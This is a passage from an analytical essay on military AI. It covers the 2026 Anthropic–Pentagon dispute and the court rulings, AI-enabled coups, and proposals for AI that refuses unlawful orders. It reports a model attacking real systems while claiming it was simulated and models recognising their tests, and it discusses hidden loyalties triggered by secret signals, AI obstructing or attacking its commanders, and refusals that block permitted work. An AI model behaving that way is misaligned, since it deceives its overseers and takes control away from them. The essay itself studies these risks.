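Successful predictions would be the most direct evidence. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish the failure rates it expects in situations the model has never faced, and let outsiders measure the actual rates. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 would have failed this check. If developers' predictions were accurate for several models in a row, including one that differed a lot from its predecessor, it would be hard to argue that nobody can predict when these systems will fail.

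Developers could also show that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Researchers would strengthen or suppress the internal signals linked to suspicion of a test and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If its behaviour stayed the same, ordinary test results would be much more informative. Mythos 5.2 might pass this check, but cheema complains that Anthropic hasn't published enough for anyone to tell.

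An army could get better evidence by running a model alongside its staff in real operations, without acting on the model's recommendations. The data would be real, so the model would have no artificial scenario to recognise. After 30,000 recommendations, investigators could compare them with what they had since learned about each target. The army should also pay a hostile team to try to make the model fail, because an enemy who doesn't know the model exists won't yet be trying to fool it.

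This would work best for tasks like defending a ship against missiles, where people soon learn whether the object on the radar was a missile, and worst for choosing which men in a town to attack. The US military and its critics still disagree about how many civilians died in Somalia, and the army that used Lavender may have tested it against the same kind of surveillance data that the software had learned from. If nobody can find out whether a target was a fighter, nobody can count the failures, so running 30,000 trials would be no better than running 300.

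## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

Since tests leave so much uncertain, somebody has to judge whether a model is ready for use in weapons. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed over who should make that judgment. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons, saying it wasn't reliable enough. The Pentagon replied that the matter should be decided by law and by the military, and declared the company a risk to national security.

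### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep to these limits, because it couldn't technically enforce them or see how the military was using Claude.

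For two years the Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while they were discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

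After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir what part Claude had played. Anthropic has called the question routine, but it alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who was negotiating with the company. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael wondered what would happen in the next fight if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". Claude was then the only AI model of its kind that the Pentagon could use for classified work.

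On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential.

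Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

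Michael had meanwhile turned to other suppliers. OpenAI reached a deal, Elon Musk's xAI joined the companies cleared for classified work, and the Pentagon was trying to add Google. Michael told the *All-In* podcast that he wanted to give them all "the same exact terms". Ma describes OpenAI's deal as similar to the one Anthropic had, but doesn't quote it. Amodei disagreed, calling the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in what the news site The Information published as an internal memo. He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, also had doubts. She resigned over surveillance and lethal autonomy, which she thought "deserved more deliberation than they got".

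### What Amodei argued

Amodei's case against supplying Claude for autonomous weapons has five steps.

1. Fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence.
2. Today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them.
3. The weapons also need proper oversight and guardrails, which don't exist yet, because they can't be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day.
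4. Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk.
5. So, for now, Anthropic will not supply Claude for such weapons.

Amodei made a claim about his own product, much as a tyre company might refuse to sell its tyres for racing. He didn't say that machines should never decide to kill, or object to weapons that run on other software. Many people on both sides thought his position was broader than this.

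The second and third steps are separate conditions. A model could pass every reliability test while the military still had no good way to limit where it operated or to stop it. Amodei doesn't say what the guardrails would be or how rarely a model would have to fail, so the Pentagon couldn't know what evidence would persuade Anthropic to lift the restriction. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, which would have been a good opportunity to agree on a standard, but he says it didn't accept.

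Amodei's comparison with professional troops is the weakest part of his argument. The crew of the *Vincennes* were professionals, and he is comparing Claude with much the same ideal soldier that Heller complains about. He needs only the more modest claim that current models would do worse than whatever they replaced. That was probably true in February 2026, at least for attacks on people, but he offered no figures.

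Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance for almost the opposite reason, which is that he fears it would work. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Going through them all used to take too many people, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better models would make this worse, so improving the technology won't resolve the objection, though a change in the law by Congress might. In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic also raised a lesser concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

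A promise to use Claude lawfully therefore doesn't address Amodei's objection on surveillance, which is that the law allows too much of it. The promise does more to address his objection on weapons, because if Claude is as unreliable as he says, the laws of war already forbid many of the uses he feared. But under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's lawyers would decide whether Claude was too unreliable, which they didn't need to do under the old terms.

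Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This may be sincere, but it made its argument less clear. Better test results can resolve doubts about reliability but not a moral objection, so the Pentagon had some reason to wonder whether Anthropic would drop its limits once its models improved.

### What counts as "fully autonomous"

Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft experiments with Kahn, oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons under President Biden. He told Jordan Schneider in the podcast episode *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic's position was "very reasonable" and that the company was probably right about the limits of language models. But he thought Anthropic did everyone a disservice by talking about "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what the phrase means.

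Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and attack of targets. He contrasts them with the "partially autonomous" weapons used in Ukraine, which he calls vital. Most of the examples below come from Horowitz, and the middle two are hard to classify.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon chooses | Fully autonomous? |
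|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts its link | The target | How to reach it | Probably not |
| Missile that homes in on radars | The type of target and the area | Which radar to hit | Unclear |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | The type of target and the area | What is a tank, and which one to hit | Unclear |
| AI that plans its own attack | A broad goal | Targets, timing and method | Yes |

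Nobody supervises the missile once a pilot has fired it, and Horowitz notes that the radar it finds might be on top of a school. The missile could count as fully autonomous by Amodei's definition, yet armed forces have used such missiles since the 1980s. If the definition excludes the missile because a person chose the type of target, it may also exclude the tank-hunting drone, even though that drone can mistake a tractor for a tank. A contract that used the phrase "fully autonomous" without explaining it would leave commanders unsure which weapons it covered.

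Horowitz also doubted that the Pentagon wanted what Anthropic was refusing. As far as he knew, it wasn't trying to build weapons that ran on language models, and he found it hard to imagine such a weapon passing the Pentagon's own review. A drone that recognises tanks needs only a small program trained on pictures of tanks.

He was sympathetic to drawing the line more simply, by supplying a model only through the cloud, on distant servers. An autonomous weapon has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only on those servers can't control it. But the model can still choose targets before anyone launches the weapon. Horowitz worries more about this kind of use, in which senior leaders trust an AI's recommendations too much, and Anthropic's two exceptions didn't cover it. The military was still using Claude during the war with Iran, when AI was helping it identify targets quickly.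 A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved it.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's central complaint was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A more measured version of the argument is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the law and to voters, and Amodei answers to neither for how the country fights. If every supplier could set its own limits, a commander might have to remember different companies' rules for the software, the drone and the satellite link.

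Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about a supplier of essential software that takes the business and keeps control over some lawful uses. This worry is fair when the military can't easily replace the software, as with Claude in January 2026. It is weaker once the military has several suppliers, as Michael says it soon did.

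Michael also thinks the acceptable amount of autonomy depends on the risk. His example of intercepting a missile in space is a good reason not to treat all autonomous weapons alike, and by his account Anthropic was willing to make an exception for it. But he disliked how exceptions would work. In a statement to the court, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for permission.

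If that is accurate, the proposal was terrible, because the missile might arrive before anyone answered the phone. Lin treated the proposal as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. The two sides could have solved the problem by listing the exceptions in the contract, starting with systems that shoot only at incoming missiles.

Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a mission. Anthropic answered that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The government produced no evidence against this and stopped pressing the point.

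Claude might also refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, it declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. National security users have a different version, but nobody can promise that a model will never refuse something unexpectedly.

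Finally, Anthropic might hide a change in a new version. This fear has some basis, because the Pentagon tests every version before installing it, but tests can miss things, as Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 did. But the same fear applies to every AI company, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

The contract created a more ordinary risk that an officer unsure whether its terms allowed something would stop to ask a lawyer at a bad moment. Neither side seems to have had an example of this, and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says its exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

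### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the appeals ruling, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote.

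| | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| The law | A law on military purchasing, known as section 3252 | A broader law on supply chain security from 2018 |
| Who is a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Does it take a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
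| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Acceptable, because the matter was urgent and Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Struck down that designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a risk differently. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Under the broader law, he thought Anthropic's intentions didn't matter, though they might well be noble. Anthropic had said it has no remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever.

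The judges did disagree on free speech, and each side had some evidence. Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the designations, said the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That statement and his friendly email two days later both support Lin. She also noted that the government was still discussing uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

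But Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, before Amodei publicly refused, and his condition was that Anthropic accept the contract term, not that it keep quiet. This supports Katsas. Amodei rejected the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement, so it's impossible to tell from the timing of the response which of the two provoked it. The refusal is enough to explain why Hegseth wanted a different supplier, but not why he ordered military contractors to stop buying Claude even for non-military purposes, an order the government later admitted had no legal basis.

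Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought "manipulate" should imply deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

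Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government. Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as ongoing in November. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, but other federal agencies can use it.

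### Whether the models are ready

Neither court needed to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and neither did. According to the undisputed facts Lin listed, language models can depart from their developers' goals, and the risk is greater when they act with little supervision. Her account of the dispute doesn't mention the Pentagon claiming that Claude was ready to control a weapon.

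The judges who sided with the Pentagon partly supported Amodei's argument, perhaps without meaning to. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. They meant this as a reason to let Hegseth exclude Claude, but it is at least as good a reason not to let Claude fire missiles.

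The Pentagon's position was consistent, since it could want the freedom to use an unpredictable model for paperwork and planning while deciding for itself to keep it out of weapons. But by the autumn its lawyers had spent months describing the danger of relying on a model whose workings nobody can inspect, and that danger also applies to models made by other companies.

### Who may judge readiness

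The courts said more about authority but didn't settle the question. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, which Anthropic had never denied. Amodei had offered to help move the military to another company's AI. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its limits. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether he could have used it to force Anthropic to remove them. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could go beyond ending its own contracts and shut Anthropic out of other companies' military work.

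Whoever has the legal authority may not know enough to judge readiness. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has seen it fail in millions of conversations, but it can't see the military's requests to Claude. The Pentagon knows what it would ask a weapon to do, what the enemy would try, and how well the existing weapons work. Neither could judge readiness well without the other's information, so it is a pity that the joint research never happened.

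Anthropic's warning that its AI isn't ready for autonomous weapons is more believable than a sales pitch, because a company usually loses money by calling its own product unready. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. This financial risk doesn't prove the warning is right, however, because a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity.

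Horowitz points out that the Pentagon has strong reasons to want weapons that work, since its own people die when weapons fail. But it can also rush decisions. Commanders preparing for the war with Iran approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence was old. And Michael judged Anthropic a security risk while he was negotiating with it, although the Pentagon's own rules gave that assessment to its intelligence chief.

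The safest arrangement would let the supplier decline to sell a model for a use it thought dangerous, and let the military decline to use a model that the supplier called ready. This would sometimes delay a weapon that would have saved lives, and an enemy might deploy its own in the meantime. The arrangement would also stop working if suppliers came to expect punishment for refusing. Anthropic was rich enough to refuse and then sue, but a smaller company that depended on the Pentagon might keep its doubts to itself.

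### Whether the user can be trusted

Both courts considered whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Judge Lin found no reason to suspect the company of planning sabotage, and thought the government was really objecting to Anthropic's attitude. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic's power over future versions of its model was enough of a risk, whatever its intentions. Neither court considered whether Anthropic could trust the Pentagon, which is the most important question for surveillance and may matter for weapons too.

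Jordan Schneider asked Horowitz how much a supplier could rely on the law when, as Schneider put it, the defence secretary was telling commanders to kill everybody on a boat. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons.

He is right that a lawless military is dangerous with any weapon. But autonomous weapons would make it more dangerous, because soldiers must be willing to carry out an unlawful order, and some may refuse or report it. Similarly, without AI, an official who wants to watch millions of people needs thousands of analysts to keep quiet. A supplier that trusted the Pentagon with a spreadsheet could reasonably hesitate to provide a system that would replace these soldiers and analysts.

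Anthropic's contract was poor protection against such an official, though. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so a dishonest user could have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out. The terms could restrain only a user who kept promises but took a broad view of what the law allows. Training Claude to refuse would also restrain a dishonest user, but it would make Claude more likely to refuse in the middle of an operation, as Michael feared.

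## Proposals for AI that refuses unlawful orders

A ruler who wants to seize power or massacre civilians has always needed people to drive the tanks, guard the prisoners and fire the guns, and any of them could refuse. An AI that did these jobs and obeyed every order would remove that obstacle, so some researchers want AI to refuse unlawful orders, as the law expects soldiers to. Such refusals could protect people from an overseer with bad motives, but they would also let AI decide which orders to obey.

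### Moscow in 1991 and Beijing in 1989

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed President Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms announced that he was too ill to govern and declared a state of emergency. In fact they were holding him at his holiday house in Crimea. They sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance from the parliament building.

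The plotters planned to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August with two special units of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The commander of one unit, Alpha Group, inspected the crowds outside, and then he and the other unit's commander warned a KGB chief that an attack would end in bloodshed. Neither unit moved in, the defence minister withdrew the troops from Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

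Alpha Group had obeyed a similar order in January, when it helped seize the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, in an operation that killed 14 civilians. Gorbachev then denied ordering the attack, so by August Alpha Group's members had some reason to expect that they would take the blame for another one.

In May 1989, Chinese leaders ordered the army to impose martial law on Beijing, where protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops, who numbered 15,000 according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*. He spent five years in prison. A video of his secret trial leaked in November 2025. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that he refused partly because the students were mixed with the public.

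Xu's refusal didn't prevent the massacre. His army went into Beijing under another commander, and on 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds or, by some estimates, thousands of unarmed people, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. China's leaders had two weeks to replace one general, whereas the Soviet plotters had a few hours to replace two elite units.

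### Fifty people or one machine

Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the plot will probably fail even though each person is 95% likely to obey. If an obedient AI replaces 40 of the 50, the chance that nobody refuses rises to about 60%. If it replaces all 50, the chance is 100%.

This assumes that a single refusal stops the plot. If the plotters can replace up to four people who refuse, as China's leaders replaced Xu, they will succeed about 90% of the time.

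Real refusals also aren't independent. In the extreme case, all 50 people refuse together in 5% of plots and all obey in the other 95%. Each person is as likely to refuse as before, but the chance that nobody does rises from 8% to 95%. Real plots fall between this case and full independence. Soldiers hear the same propaganda, watch what their comrades do and take their lead from the same officers. Plotters also choose people they trust. But refusal can spread in the same way, because it is easier to disobey when the unit next to yours hasn't moved.

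Nobody knows the true rate, and 5% may be too high. In *Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026), Ellen Nohle cites research showing that people tend to obey orders even when they have no legal duty to. American law encourages this by presuming that military orders are lawful and accepting disobedience only when an order is clearly unlawful. Human refusal is therefore a weak check on any one order, but plotters can't be sure their orders will be obeyed, which may deter some of them.

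### How AI could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers of future AI that can do most jobs better than people.

| Danger | How it could work | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them | Rules for government use of AI, and AI that won't help with a coup |
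| Hidden loyalty | The head of an AI company secretly trains its models to obey them, and an army buys the models | Audits of models and their training, and buying from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | A few people keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons | Sharing access with several groups, and more oversight of AI companies |

There has never been a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on what has stopped ordinary coups and on how capable AI becomes. AI can't yet replace soldiers, so plotters would still need people to occupy a capital. But AI can already do much of the work of analysts, planners and hackers, and the example of the 50 people suggests that replacing only some of them would matter.

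AI that refuses unlawful orders would help most against a leader who openly controls the system. It would help little against hidden loyalty, because whoever trained the model could teach it to make an exception for their own orders.

### What a law-following AI would have to recognise

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose legally requiring AI to obey the law, especially when it works for a government. Such an AI would be loyal to whoever it worked for, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its boss and it probably won't get caught. A henchman may still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit.

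O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. An American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus and steer it over the side, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers. Human hackers might have refused because they thought it was murder or were afraid of prison. An AI need not have either reason, so O'Keefe and colleagues want its designers to give it a reason to refuse.

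To refuse this order, the AI would have to recognise that the target was a civilian, that its own part in the operation would help to kill him, and that no law allowed this. Recognising that the order is unlawful is the easy part. O'Keefe and colleagues relied on tests in which GPT-4, an older model, applied legal rules correctly about 82% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, and by 2025 one was earning several A+ grades in law school exams.

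Establishing the facts is much harder, because the AI may know only what its users tell it. The president could falsely say that the bus was carrying terrorists. She could also divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, so that one agent looked up the route, another tested the bus's software for weaknesses and a third sent a steering command. Plotters deceive soldiers in these ways too, but soldiers may hear about the crash on the news and talk to each other afterwards.

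A user could also tell the AI that the operation was an exercise. Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while writing that it was in a simulation, so this lie might work well. Letting the AI check what it is told against other sources and remember its earlier tasks would make it harder to fool, but would also give one system a much fuller view of the army's secrets.

Even an AI that was very good at refusing to commit crimes wouldn't prevent most honest mistakes. If it had relied on the old record that labelled the school in Minab as a military site, it would have detected nothing unlawful to refuse.

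### Whose reading of the law

People often disagree about what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the AI rely on its own legal reasoning, but worry that it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the AI predict what a court would decide. The AI would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or getting a pardon, since neither makes an act legal.

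Many of the rules that bind a government never reach a court. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Department of Justice. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI to reject such an interpretation. This is the most important case for guarding against a leader with bad motives, because if the AI must accept whatever the president's lawyers write, a president who wants to commit a crime needs only one cooperative lawyer. But an AI that may overrule those lawyers has more say about the law than an elected president's appointees.

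If courts have the final say, one judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every government AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Xu's trial is a difficult case for the whole approach. The court convicted him of "the crime of disobeying a martial law order", according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). An AI in his position that accurately predicted how Chinese courts would rule would have led the troops into Beijing. In Moscow, the courts' view of the emergency would probably have depended on who won.

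A law-following AI protects people only as well as their country's laws and courts do. O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about the United States, where the law forbids a president to murder an opponent. But even there, some wrong orders are lawful, and an AI that followed only the law would obey them. In *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, Braver (2026) argues that the professional code of American officers requires them to obey lawful orders and disobey unethical ones, so an officer given an order that is both lawful and unethical cannot satisfy the code.

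The alternative is to give the AI moral principles that its users can't override. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law because elected legislatures make it, it is written down, and courts can settle disputes about it. If an army's AI followed moral principles instead, the company that trained it would probably choose them.

### Refusing an order and fighting the person who gave it

The word "refusal" can cover very different behaviour, and a mistake matters more in some cases than in others.

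| What the AI does | Example | If the AI is wrong about the law |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | It won't hack the candidate's bus | A lawful mission waits, or people carry it out |
| Reports | It also tells a judge about the order | An innocent officer faces an investigation, and secrets may leak |
| Obstructs | It locks the president's staff out of military networks | The army loses control of its own equipment |
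| Attacks | It disables the vehicles of troops who are obeying the order | A machine starts a mutiny |

*Law-Following AI* proposes only that an AI refuse unlawful orders. Xu likewise refused to lead his troops but didn't turn them against the government. An AI that obstructed or attacked its commanders would need to be right about far more than the law, including who else was in the plot and what would happen next. It would also be very hard to distinguish from an AI seizing power for itself.

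Letting an AI report unlawful orders is more appealing, because if the agents in the story had only declined, the president could have looked for someone else to kill her opponent, and nobody would have warned him. But an AI that could contact outsiders on its own initiative would be a security risk, so designers would have to decide in advance whom it could tell.

The difference between declining and acting is also less clear than it appears in the table. An AI that declines to plan a bombing leaves things as they were, but if it declines to shoot at an incoming missile, the missile hits. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that an autonomous weapon might wrongly refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the allies relying on it.

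### Is refusal too much discretion?

An AI that refuses an order is using its own discretion. Anyone who thinks AI is too unpredictable to choose whom to kill therefore needs to explain why it should be allowed to decide which orders to obey.

The best answer to the objection that AI will sometimes refuse lawful orders is that wrong refusals are usually easier to correct than wrong obedience. An army can usually destroy a building tomorrow if it wrongly spares it today, but it can't bring back people it wrongly killed. This argument is strong for planned strikes, surveillance and hacking, but it fails for urgent defence, where refusal would be most dangerous. However, the systems used for urgent defence are mostly the ones that least need the ability to refuse. For example, a ship's gun that can shoot only at missiles is of little use to someone who wants to overthrow a government.

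The AI could still often refuse lawful orders. Suppose one order in 10,000 is criminal, and the AI refuses every criminal order but also one lawful order in 1,000. It would refuse about ten lawful orders for each criminal one, and officers would soon ask for a way to switch the refusals off. There are several ways to reduce this problem and leave less to the AI's discretion.

The AI could decline the order and refer it to a person, who would decide whether to go ahead. That person can't be the commander who gave the order, because the commander may be the one breaking the law. If it were a judge or an officer outside the chain of command, a plotter would need that person's help too. Suppose a plot needs approval from 20 different officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them approve is about 36%, so referral can restore some of the protection that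 was lost when AI replaced the soldiers. But it requires time and a working radio link. It would also fail if the officers spent only 20 seconds on each approval, as some Israeli officers reportedly did on each of Lavender's targets.

**An AI could refuse only manifestly unlawful orders.** Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* recounts a US military court's ruling in a case about the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968. The court ruled that following orders is no excuse if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful. An AI that used this test would refuse to shoot prisoners but obey when the law was in doubt, so it would wrongly refuse fewer orders.

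This test can fail because people who seize power usually try to make it look legal. The Soviet vice-president, one of the plotters, claimed to be standing in for Gorbachev because Gorbachev was ill. An AI that believed him might have found nothing manifestly unlawful in the state of emergency, though it should still have judged an order to fire on the crowd manifestly unlawful.

People could write a short list of orders that the AI must always refuse, much as Ronald Arkin's governor blocked attacks that broke its prohibitions. For example, the AI might have to refuse to help attack people inside its own country without a court's approval. Legislators could debate the list, and testers could check each rule. O'Keefe and colleagues reject relying on such lists because modern AI can read the law itself and apply it to cases that no one foresaw. AI does have this ability, but using it makes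 the AI's refusals harder to predict. Until people can predict them better, it seems safer to give the AI a short public list and send doubtful orders to a person than to rely on the AI's general legal judgement.

*The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) proposes that a future military AI should reject even some lawful orders, if it finds that the commander is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. The paper compares this to an anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error by lowering the aircraft's nose. But a commander's motives would be much harder for an AI to measure than an aircraft's angle, and even anti-stall systems can fail. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software of this kind acted on false sensor readings and kept pushing the nose down.

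### What refusal does to the people in charge

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel objects to machine refusal for a different reason, arguing that preventing people from breaking the law isn't the same as enabling them to follow it. If a weapon won't fire on a crowd, the officer who gave the order hasn't complied with the law, even though no crime took place.

The objection would presumably not matter to the people in the crowd, but it also has a practical side. Officers who expect the AI to catch unlawful orders may check less carefully themselves. They might even treat its failure to refuse an order as legal approval, which would give them confidence in a crime if the AI had received false information. An army could reduce this risk by continuing to punish officers for unlawful orders that the AI refused, as courts punish people for attempted murder.

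O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI, without giving it the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, sees a parallel in the Spanish legal category of entities without legal personality. Some participants at the workshop on law-following AI feared that giving AI legal duties would draw attention away from its developers.

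### Who controls the refusals

A company that trains an army's AI to refuse murder also influences what else the AI will refuse. This might give the company power over the army, even if nobody intended that. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic had a similar worry about future versions of Claude.

Companies also change their policies. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI replaced its broad ban on military uses with narrower limits in 2024. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue that AI companies' "red lines" set a remarkably low bar because they concentrate on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. A company's limits could leave an army without a tool in battle if they are too strict, or civilians without protection if they are too loose. Either way, the company would be making a decision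 that affects people who never chose it.

Basing an AI's refusals on public law instead of company policy would reduce this power. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI obeys the law before giving it any official power. Outside testers could run the checks, and buying from several suppliers would make it harder for one company to disable an army. Testing for a hidden loyalty would be much harder. A model loyal to its developer might refuse every unlawful order in the tests and obey one only after receiving a secret signal. Recent models already recognise many of their tests.

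The government could avoid depending on the company by keeping its own copy of the model and correcting any wrong refusals itself. But anyone who can correct refusals can also remove them. If the defence minister has that power, the AI may stop a colonel from committing a crime but not the minister. If only the company has it, the army has to ask the company to fix its weapons during a war. A possible compromise, similar to the two-key permission in Arkin's design, would require both the defence ministry and a court or legislative committee to agree to any change. This would be slow, and the two bodies could still conspire, but a leader who wanted an obedient AI would again need other people's help to get one.

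## Rules on human control of weapons and nuclear launch

Governments have mostly written rules about testing weapons, training people, and making sure that a person plays some part in each decision to use force. They haven't yet built machines that refuse unlawful orders. The person's part in the decision matters a great deal, because someone can approve the use of force without checking it, just as the second person to sign a cheque can sign without reading the amount.

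### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

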